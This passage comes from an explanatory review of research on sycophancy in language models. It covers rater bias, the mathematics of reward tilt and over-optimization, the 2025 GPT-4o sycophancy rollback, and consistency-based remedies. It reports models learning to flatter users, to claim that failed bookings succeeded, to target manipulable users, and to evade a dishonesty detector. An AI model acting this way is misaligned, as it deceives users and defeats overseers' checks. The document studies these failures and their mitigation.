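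Assertive texts also got higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), and reward models trained on such ratings can learn to favor stated confidence. The correlation alone doesn't show that the tone caused the higher scores, since better answers may also sound more assured. To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues included some texts that answered a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a text less accurate. This suggests that when people judge an answer to be bad in one respect, they tend to rate it lower in others too.

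### Users asking about their own lives

Unlike the crowdworkers in these experiments, users often have a personal stake in the answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examines people seeking personal advice. Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when the user described deception or something illegal. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, even a single interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

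A preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. The researchers also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the community had decided they were. On average, the models told the poster they weren't at fault in 51% of these cases.

In one experiment, 804 participants read such a dispute, imagined being the person who posted it, and read an AI reply that either sided with them or said they were wrong. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

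In both experiments, people rated the affirming replies 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use the model again. They also trusted the model more, by 6% to 9% depending on the experiment and the kind of trust. Both groups called their model "objective" or "fair" about equally often. Participants who got the affirming model apparently took its support as sound judgement, which makes it hard for them to allow for the flattery when they rate the answer.

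It is less clear how much these results show about truth, because there is no answer key for whether somebody was right to leave a friend off a guest list. The Reddit verdicts give a consensus, but they probably reflect American norms, as acknowledged in the preprint. In the live experiment, the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts, so the critical chatbot may often have been the one that was wrong.

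Each participant got only one kind of reply, so the figures compare ratings from people who received support with ratings from people who received condemnation. Some in the second group may simply have disliked being scolded by a chatbot whose verdict was fixed in advance. A chatbot that weighed both sides, or disagreed kindly, might have been rated closer to the supportive one or even above it. The live experiment does show a preference for affirmation that doesn't depend on whether the user deserves it. Training a model on such users' ratings would therefore reward it for affirming the undeserving as well. But a difference of 9% in average ratings is modest, and on a question with a checkable answer, the value of being right might outweigh it.

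### When the person who asked also rates the answer

Raters and users differ in ways that could matter for training. A paid rater usually has no stake in the answer, follows written instructions and compares many answers on subjects they may know little about. A user wants something from the answer and often already has a view. Developers can learn from both. OpenAI's handling of user feedback became an issue when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

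Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a precise measure of the bias at stake. Take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief, and pair an answer that endorses the belief with one that corrects it. If p is the probability that a rater prefers the endorsement, the bias for that prompt is

B = the average of ln(p / (1 − p)) over all such pairs

When the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the learned reward favours endorsement on average exactly when B, the average log-odds that raters choose endorsement, is above zero. Endorsement can win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward, because lopsided preferences count for more. If endorsement wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, it wins 54% of comparisons, but B is about −0.09, so the reward favours correction. Raters who mildly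 enjoy agreement but firmly reject an outrageous falsehood can therefore produce a reward that favours truth. In the public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested, endorsement scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why B might be positive. A rater may prefer an answer that feels supportive of the user, even without sharing the user's belief, or may share the belief and so think the answer endorsing it is correct. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person holds the belief by definition. They call this the author-coupling conjecture, and predict that such ratings will lead to more sycophantic reward models and policies than ratings from independent people.

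Some invented numbers show how much the choice of rater could matter. Suppose 30% of people hold a misconception. They choose the answer that endorses it 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses that answer 25% of the time. Independent raters drawn from the whole population will then choose the endorsing answer 41.5% of the time, which gives a score gap of −0.34, and the reward will favour the correction. If the raters are instead the people who asked, who hold the misconception, they will choose the endorsing answer 80% of the time. The gap is then +1.39, and the reward will favour the endorsing answer.

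Shapira and colleagues don't test the conjecture in their main experiments, which compare scores from existing reward models. Sharma and colleagues had a similar expectation. They kept the person who held the belief separate from the rater because they thought this would make the feedback more reliable. The two experiments in the Cheng and colleagues preprint allow a rough comparison. The affirming model's lead in the ratings was about the same whether people discussed their own conflict in a live chat or read about a stranger's, at 9% for quality and 13% for reuse in each case. If a personal stake were the main source of the bias, we would expect a bigger lead in the live chats.

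This is only weak evidence against the conjecture, because the readers had been asked to put themselves in the poster's place, the disputes were different, and a single reply is not much like a long chat. A proper test would collect ratings of the same answers from both the people who asked and strangers.

Raters' independence from users may also weaken quickly in practice. Hosking and colleagues told the crowdworkers who scored quality to imagine that they had sent the prompt and to consider how happy they would be with each answer. This instruction encourages raters to adopt the user's wishes, and perhaps the user's mistakes.

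Users know their own circumstances, though, and can sometimes try the answer out. Someone who asked how to fix a program can run the fix to see whether it works, while a rater who only reads it may be guessing. Author-coupled ratings might therefore be more truthful than independent ones when users soon find out that an answer is wrong, and less truthful on matters of belief, where they seldom do.

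### Better raters and better instructions

If many bad choices come from ignorance or haste, developers could hire more knowledgeable raters or tell raters more clearly what to reward. Hosking and colleagues think trained, well-motivated raters would at least partly solve the problems they found. Careful judges might catch more errors, since in their own checks of texts with no style instruction, Hosking and colleagues found factual errors almost five times as often as the crowdworkers did. But they checked only 300 texts, and having experts rank answers on the scale of the InstructGPT project would be expensive.

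*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of how developers use feedback to improve text generation, notes that different groups of experts may also disagree about the same material. It recommends measuring how much raters agree, writing clear guidelines, and asking raters to explain their rankings, which can reduce bias.

Measuring agreement between raters helps find careless raters and vague questions. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers' agreement was 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error, on a scale where 1 means they always agree. But agreement can't reveal an error that every rater makes. Five raters who all believe a confidently stated falsehood agree perfectly, and if a sixth notices the error, a developer who discards dissenting ratings as noise may throw away the only correct one.

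There is better evidence that instructions can change what raters pay attention to. Hosking and colleagues also collected overall quality scores from raters who had just checked each text for errors, and these scores followed the errors more closely than scores from raters who had seen no checklist. Asking raters to look for factual mistakes before they choose a winner could therefore make them give more weight to truth.

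Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model would choose truthful replies more often if asked to. Before each conversation, they added a short exchange in which the user asked for a truthful answer and told the assistant to ignore any mistaken beliefs. They then asked a model to write sycophantic replies to misconceptions and had the reward model choose the best of up to 4,096. With the added exchange, it chose truthful replies more often, so it had learned some information about truth that it didn't fully use by default. It still did much worse than an ideal judge that always chooses a truthful reply if there is one. On the hardest misconceptions, the ideal judge had only sycophantic replies to choose from about 25% of the time, while the reward model without the added exchange chose a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time.

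Instructions to check facts have limited effect when raters lack the time to follow them. The crowdworkers who missed most of the factual errors in assertive texts had been told to check the facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for each pair of texts, at a median rate of just over £13 an hour, which works out to less than three minutes per pair.

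## How training changes a model when approval and truth partly agree

If ratings favour truth on most prompts but a pleasing falsehood on others, whether the trained model is truthful depends on how training uses the scores. We can calculate this exactly for an idealized version of RLHF.

### Which answers become more likely

For a single prompt, Shapira and colleagues write the quantity that training maximizes as

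average of r(y) − (1/β) · average of ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where r, π and π₀ are again the score, the policy and the starting model, and both averages are over the policy's answers. Here β stands for optimization pressure. It is the inverse of the penalty strength that had the same letter earlier, so a penalty strength of 0.05 corresponds to β = 20.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This requires r(y) − (1/β) · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) to be the same for every answer, and rearranging gives

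π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(βr(y)) / Z

Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by a weight, e^(βr), that depends only on its score.

Now take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the belief and 0 for one that corrects it. The starting model agrees at a rate equal to the average of A. The trained policy agrees at a rate equal to the average of A · e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the first from the second gives

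change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

with the covariance taken over the starting model's answers. Since Z is always positive, sycophancy on that prompt rises exactly when agreeing with the false belief covaries positively with the weight. The same formula works for any other behaviour in place of A, such as hedging or citing sources.

Under weak optimization, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr. If p is the share of the starting model's answers that agree, the formula becomes

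change in agreement ≈ β · p(1 − p) · (mean score of agreeing answers − mean score of corrections)

The difference in brackets is the reward tilt. If the tilt is negative, light training makes the model less sycophantic, as the truth view predicts, but if it is positive, even light training makes the model more sycophantic.

Under strong optimization, mean scores matter much less because an answer's weight grows exponentially with its score. At β = 2, an answer that scores 3 has about 400 times the weight of one that scores 0, so a few very high-scoring answers can outweigh all the others.

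An invented example shows how this can reverse the effect of training. Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers agree with the user's false belief. Of these, 90% are clumsy and score −0.5, while 10% are polished and score 3. All corrections score 0. The agreeing answers average −0.15, so the tilt favours correction.

| Optimization pressure β | Weight of a polished agreeing answer (a correction has weight 1) | Share of answers that agree | Average score |
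|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 1 | 20.0% | −0.03 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 19.9% | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 22.3% | 0.19 |
| 1 | 20 | 39.0% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 403 | 91.0% | 2.71 |

Agreement falls slightly at first, returns to its starting level at a β of about 0.22, and then rises steeply. The average score rises throughout. A developer who checked the model after light training would find it slightly more truthful, but could not tell from the later scores that the improvement had reversed.

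Strong optimization can also favour the truth. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample in which all agreeing answers score 1 and most corrections score 0, but a few corrections score much higher. If a tenth of the corrections score 3 and the model again starts with 20% agreement, agreement rises to about 23% at β = 0.5 but falls to about 4% at β = 2.

Best-of-N follows a similar rule but weights answers by rank. It multiplies an answer's probability by N · U^(N−1), where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than that answer. With N = 100, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 37 times as likely, and one at the 90th percentile becomes about 340 times less likely.

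The starting model's own knowledge offers some protection. Shapira and colleagues point out that if the model is confident of the facts, its probability p of agreeing with a falsehood is close to zero, so p(1 − p) is too, and training has little to amplify. But this protection also weakens under stronger optimization. If one answer in a thousand agrees with the falsehood, and training gives agreeing answers on average a thousand times the weight of corrections, the trained policy will agree about half the time.

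### How often real reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the tilt on prompts from Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests. In one prompt, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think the answer is yes but aren't sure. For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues told a model to support the user's stance in 64 answers and to put accuracy first in another 64. They then scored all 128 with open reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each trained on human comparisons.

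Corrections had the higher mean score on all but the 30% to 40% of prompts mentioned earlier, which fits the truth view's claim about averages. But the exceptions are too common to dismiss. Their share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user only suggested one.

Some of this tilt may come from style. The instruction to support the user probably produced warmer and more assertive answers, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. Some of the prompts are also poor tests of truth. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. Commercial developers often use much larger reward models, which might do better or worse.

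The researchers then tested whether the tilt predicts the effect of optimization. They divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt, took a separate model that had learned only from examples, and applied best-of-N to its answers. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where the tilt favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The tilt, which is a mean gap, predicted the direction of change for each group, though in principle the highest-scoring answers could have reversed it.

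They also compared that model with an existing version of it trained further with reinforcement learning. The later version was more sycophantic overall, even though the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. Both can be true because a few prompts with large shifts towards agreement can outweigh many with small shifts towards correction. The later version may also have been trained on a reward with a different bias, so the comparison can't identify the cause.

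The measure of rater bias described earlier, B, equals the tilt only when the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices perfectly. Otherwise, a positive B guarantees a positive tilt only if B is large enough. Suppose all the choice probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions are off by an average of two percentage points. By Shapira and colleagues' bound, B must then exceed 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.22. A poorly fitting reward model could therefore lose a mild rater bias or introduce a tilt that the raters don't have.

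### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If training amplifies agreement, developers could lower the score of agreeing answers by just enough to cancel the effect. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such correction. On prompts where the user's belief is false, it replaces the reward r with r − λA, where

λ = (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀)

Here m₁ is the average weight of the starting model's agreeing answers and m₀ that of its corrections. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already reduces agreement and λ is zero. The resulting policy is the closest one to what ordinary training would have reached, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, so it should keep most of what the model learned from the rest of the reward.

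In the invented example, λ is zero at β = 0.1, about 0.28 at β = 0.5 and about 1.85 at β = 2, so a penalty large enough for light training would be much too small for heavy training. The penalty also only brings agreement back to the original 20%, and it lowers the probability of all agreeing answers by the same factor, polished or not. The polished share of agreeing answers rises from 10% before training to 99% after penalized training at β = 2, so users hear the falsehood as often as before but in a more convincing form.

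The penalty depends on a detector that recognizes agreement. Developers could use another language model, a small trained classifier, or a probe that detects agreement from a model's internal activity. Shapira and colleagues warn that people often state their views implicitly and that an answer can endorse a view through selective framing, so any detector will make mistakes, and training may reinforce the agreeing answers it misses. In the example at β = 2, if the detector misses one polished agreeing answer in ten, those answers keep their weight of 403, and agreement rises to about 55% instead of staying at 20%.

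Developers must also know that the user's belief is false, or they will penalize the model for agreeing with people who are right. If they reliably know this, they could often reward the correct answer directly. The penalty is most useful when they can train on a set of known misconceptions and expect the effect to carry over to other misconceptions. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N, but they didn't train a model with their own version of the penalty.

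### When the reward model misjudges its own raters

A reward model trained on a limited number of comparisons also overrates some answers that its raters wouldn't like. Strong optimization favours these answers too, which can make the policy worse even by the raters' own standards, a problem called reward over-optimization.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured what happens when a policy is optimized against an imperfect reward model. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Both scores rose at first, but later the gold score fell while the proxy score kept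 rising.

They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting model, which is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the policy's answers. Writing d for the square root of that divergence, they found that these formulas fit the gold score well:

- for best-of-N, d · (a − b · d)
- for reinforcement learning, d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy's size and how much data it was trained on. The best-of-N score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The researchers chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000.

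Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller policy's. The drift penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings.

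Their analysis of noise bears on the truth view's assumption that errors are mostly scattered. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting answers with high proxy scores then still raises the gold score, by a fraction

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

of the apparent gain. With equal variances, half of the gain is real. Noise of this kind slows progress but never reverses it. Since the gold score did eventually fall, the proxies' errors must have been more extreme than normal noise, or related to the answers in some way that optimization could exploit. The assumption that errors are unpredictable is therefore doing a lot of work in the truth view, and it has to hold for the reward model as well as for the raters.

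Training methods that learn directly from pairs of answers, without a separate reward model, also over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers as its gold standard, and found that the formula describing over-optimization in reinforcement learning fit these methods too. Correcting for answer length didn't help, and may have made over-optimization worse.

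Newer work shows how slowly more data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in gold score from M comparisons at a KL divergence of K. The gain grows roughly in proportion to

√( the smaller of ln M and K )

Once K passes about ln M, moving further from the starting model brings no reliable benefit and risks over-optimization. Increasing the data from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises √(ln M) by only about 22%. In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains.

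In all these experiments, the gold standard is itself a model's ranking of answers by quality. If raters prefer a particular falsehood, a model that predicts their preferences well will score it highly too. Over-optimization is therefore a separate problem from reward tilt. Collecting more comparisons reduces over-optimization but not a tilt that comes from the raters. Stopping training early limits the damage from both, but also loses any improvements that further training would have brought.

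### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

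OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from the same week, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The later post explained that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

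The reward tilt shows how adding a signal could have this effect even if the old one doesn't change. As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores correction 0.6 higher than agreement on some prompt, while user ratings score agreement 1.0 higher than correction. A weighted average of the two favours correction if user ratings have less than 37.5% of the weight, and agreement if they have more. Changes that each look harmless when developers test them alone can together make the average favour agreement.

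OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good, and users in small trials seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check specifically for sycophancy and decided to launch based on the users' response. The trials couldn't be an independent check because they measured users' approval, which the new signal had trained the model to win.

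The episode is the best-known case of user feedback making a deployed model less honest, and it fits the approval view well. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, several things changed at once, and neither post reports the effect of removing one change at a time. It also doesn't settle whether people who rate answers to their own questions are more biased than independent raters, because OpenAI published no comparison of the two. It gives some support to the oversight view, since a different reward, the main signal, had apparently kept the same tendency under control.

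### Training on feedback from users who can be misled

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already studied this kind of training in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had trained to be safe, and had another language model play the users and rate the answers. After each round of conversations, they trained Llama towards answers with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones.

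They built four settings. In one, users asked for support with a harmful habit they wanted to continue. In another, users asked for advice on trying something harmful for the first time, and in a third, they asked political questions that revealed their opinions. In the setting most relevant to truth, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight. The booking tool always returned an error that users couldn't see, and they tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned it.

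The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had gone wrong, or to talk the user out of the trip. In the other settings it learned to encourage harmful habits, leave out the risks of dangerous choices and agree with extreme political views. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the model rarely showed most of them at the start. Models with up to 27 billion parameters from Gemma 2, another open model family, also became more harmful.

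The researchers then had only some of the simulated users reward harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% did, the model learned to recognize them from their background details and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. We would expect this from the reweighting formula, which applies separately to each prompt. If these users can be identified from their prompts, the honest preferences of the other 98% don't protect them. The model can therefore learn to mislead an identifiable minority even when the reward overwhelmingly favours good answers on average.

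Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the model no longer learned to claim false success, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. Using a detector of dishonest answers had again pushed training towards dishonest answers that were harder to detect.

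Standard tests often showed no increase in sycophancy after this training. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's. Adding the safety data improved the scores but left the harmful behaviour largely in place. General tests rarely include the cues that trigger a targeted behaviour, so developers may have to inspect conversations like those in the training data.

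The researchers also had the trained model write out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. This makes it hard to tell whether the answers were dishonest in the strict sense. The model might have represented the advice as bad and given it anyway, or training might have changed what it represented as good. Williams and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

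The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. The researchers told the simulator what some users would reward, and they acknowledge that the setting about trying something harmful is unrealistic. The results show that a model can learn to find and exploit such preferences in training when they exist, but not how common they are among real people. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses, though it can still learn errors that many raters share.

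### Sycophancy in newer models

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Such tests could catch broad flattery of the kind users noticed in 2025. But the results from Williams and colleagues suggest that a good score on them is much weaker evidence that a model doesn't mislead particular users.

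Yao and colleagues (2026) still found sycophancy in open models, and Cheng and colleagues (2026) still found it in personal advice. The two studies measured different behaviours, so they don't give a single overall level of sycophancy. A model could improve on factual questions and still be too supportive about personal conflicts.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, measured how changing the reward affected a model's sycophancy. They asked the model true-or-false questions while a simulated user pressed a view. After their training, the rate at which the model changed its answer under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

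For each question, they sampled a group of answers from the model, along with the model's predictions of how the group would answer. They gave an answer a higher reward if it was more common in the group than predicted, and gave predictions a higher reward for being accurate. Training on this reward, which used neither human ratings nor correct answers, reduced sycophancy about as much as training on the correct answers did, but it used considerably more computing power than other methods.

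This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can reduce sycophancy when the reward doesn't depend on pleasing anyone. But the result covers only one benchmark of true-or-false questions and models that researchers could retrain themselves, so neither the 23% nor the 4% is an estimate for the leading commercial systems. The reward also reflects what the model has already learned, including any misconceptions, so training could make the model better at defending them against users who are right.

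## Whether consistency marks a true answer

Mytsyk and colleagues reduced sycophancy by comparing a model's answers with one another, without human ratings. The argument for such methods is that a question usually has one correct answer and many wrong ones. A model that has learned the correct answer should give it most of the time, while a model that is guessing should give different answers on different tries. An answer the model repeats often is then more likely to be true, and developers could reward it without knowing the correct answer.

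A developer can check a model's answers for agreement in several ways. Suppose the question is whether antibiotics shorten a cold. The developer can ask it five times and count how often each answer appears, or ask it once plainly and once after the user has said that antibiotics worked last time. The developer can also ask what causes colds and what antibiotics act on, then check that the answers fit together, or put the original question to a different model. A false answer can pass some of these checks and fail others, so it matters which kind of agreement a method rewards.

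### Repeated samples and majority votes

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the true one with probability p each time. A majority of five samples is then correct with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Majority voting amplifies the model's existing tendency to answer a question correctly or incorrectly. With five samples, the majority is correct about 68% of the time if each sample has a 60% chance of being correct, but only about 32% of the time if that chance is 40%, just as with five raters. With 101 samples, the figures are about 98% and 2%.

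The argument for consistency depends heavily on how a model's errors are distributed. Suppose a model gives the true answer 40% of the time and each of six false answers 10% of the time. The most common answer among five samples is then true about 60% of the time, if ties are broken at random. If all the model's errors were the same false answer, that would fall to 32%.

*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) compares the agreement among wrong votes with the agreement expected if those votes were spread evenly across the wrong options. If a question has C options and the model is right with probability p, an even spread puts (1 − p)/(C − 1) of all votes on each wrong option, or 10% each for four options and 70% accuracy. The paper notes that language models' errors are rarely spread so evenly. A single plausible wrong option can attract every vote, and even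 on open questions models systematically produce certain answers more often than others.

People usually state the required assumption as independence of errors, which can be confusing here. Five samples from a fixed model are independent in that one draw doesn't affect the next. But they all come from the same distribution, so an error that training has made likely is likely in every draw. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) makes this point about collecting recipe data, and concludes that agreement reflects the model's beliefs, and that checking those beliefs against the facts requires a source outside the model.

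Two models with the same average accuracy can gain different amounts from voting. One might have a 60% chance of being right on every question, and would gain eight points from a vote among five answers. Another might always be right on 60% of questions and always give the same wrong answer to each of the rest. Voting wouldn't improve its accuracy, and its answers would be unanimous on every question but right only 60% of the time.

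Real models fall in between. The nutrition paper cites work in which a majority vote over several sampled chains of reasoning raised accuracy by up to 18 points on reasoning benchmarks, and other work that detects made-up answers by how widely they vary in meaning. But Mytsyk and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues in which polling-style methods gave no consistent gain in accuracy and could amplify shared misconceptions. These findings are compatible if the kind of error matters. A slip in a long calculation can happen at many steps and lead to many different totals, while a popular misconception is a single false answer that appears many times in the model's training data.

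Some developers use the majority answer as a training reward, which makes it more important that the majority answer be true. Suppose an answer earns 1 if it matches the model's usual answer and 0 otherwise. By the reweighting formula for idealized training, at an optimization pressure of β = 2, a model that gives the true answer 60% of the time will give it 92% of the time after training. A model that gives the true answer 40% of the time, and the same false answer otherwise, will give the true answer 8% of the time. Training also removes most of the disagreement that made the signal useful, because both models now give the same answer nearly every time.

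### Claims that have to fit together

On the truth view, a false answer, such as that antibiotics shorten colds, should clash with other claims the model makes, such as that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics act only on bacteria. But a contradiction, whether a program or a questioner finds it, doesn't show which claim is false. Suppose the model is 95% confident in the claim about viruses, 60% in the claim about bacteria and 70% in the claim that antibiotics shorten colds. The smallest change that restores consistency is to drop the claim it is least confident in, which is the true one about bacteria. The model would then be consistent, but it would be wrong about what antibiotics act on as well as whether they shorten colds.

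In 2022 researchers hoped that consistency could at least reveal what a model represents as true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search, which works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They turned each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, one with the answer "Yes" and one with the answer "No". A probe, which is a small classifier, reads the activations for each text and puts out a probability that the text is true. Call these probabilities p₊ and p₋. Training adjusts the probe to minimize the average of

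(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the other term penalizes probabilities near 0.5. The loss is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, but 0.05 for 0.9 and 0.2. The formula doesn't use the correct answers.

The two texts also differ in the word "Yes" or "No", and a probe that detected only this difference would satisfy the formula without containing any knowledge. Burns and colleagues therefore normalized the activations for the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately before training. They argued that few other features of a model were likely to be consistent in the way truth is.

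Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features satisfy the same constraints. For example, a probe could label the "Yes" text true and the "No" text false whenever a question mentions an animal, and do the reverse whenever it doesn't. Its two probabilities always add up to 1, and each is either 0 or 1, so its loss is zero. A probe that gets every answer backwards also has zero loss.

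Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether training finds the bad solutions that their proof allows. In several settings, the method picked out whichever feature was most prominent in the activations, even though it had nothing to do with knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to fix this by grouping the activations into clusters and normalizing them to remove prominent but irrelevant features. That may leave fewer irrelevant features for the probe to pick up, but features other than truth can still satisfy the constraints.

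For training on human judgements, the most worrying alternative to the truth is a person's beliefs. Someone who thinks that antibiotics cure colds also thinks that the opposite is false, so a probe that tracked this person's opinions would satisfy the formula perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to also struggle to tell what a model knows from what a character it simulates would know. This is the same problem as the human simulator in the SmartVault example, and checking consistency under negation does not help with it.

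### Asking with and without the user's opinion

Consistency works better when developers know which difference between two prompts should not affect the answer. For example, a user's opinion about the greatest common divisor of two numbers has no bearing on what the divisor is. If the model changes its answer when the user states an opinion without an argument, the opinion has influenced the answer when it should not have.

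In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to ignore cues about which answer the user prefers. They used multiple-choice questions as clean prompts and made a wrapped version of each, in which the user says they like a particular wrong answer. In bias-augmented consistency training, an existing method, they recorded the model's own answer to the clean prompt and then trained it to give that answer to the wrapped one. They also introduced a version that trains the model so that its activations on the wrapped prompt match those on the clean prompt.

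They then tested the models on a different set of questions, again with a wrong suggestion from the user, and measured how often the model avoided the suggested answer:

| Model | Before training | After training on answers | After training on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
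| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The four Gemma models, Google's open models, gained 10 to 13 points in resistance from training on answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model that was already more resistant, gained only about three points from training on its own answers. Training it instead on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered its resistance to 81.4% and its accuracy on questions without a suggestion from 90% to 66%.

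Training on the model's own answers changed accuracy on plain questions by less than two points. This is expected, because the method trains the model to keep the answer it gives without pressure. Gemma 2 2B gets about 39% of the plain questions wrong, and on questions like those the method trains it to keep its wrong answer. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes good behaviour on clean prompts and could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe.

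The method also needs people to decide which cues are irrelevant. If the user adds a symptom or a test result, for example, the answer should change. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model might learn to ignore too much. They found little damage to its ability to follow instructions, but they didn't test this exhaustively.

Later work found the same benefit in a wider range of models. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that consistency training reduced sycophancy in five models from three families, all already trained as assistants. In one of them, training against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests) also reduced sycophancy, although the training data contained no sycophancy examples.

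### When consistency training entrenches a fault

Africa and Mani (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, tested what consistency training does to a model whose ordinary behaviour is already bad. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, they fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to have a specific fault, applied one of seven consistency methods, and measured the fault again.

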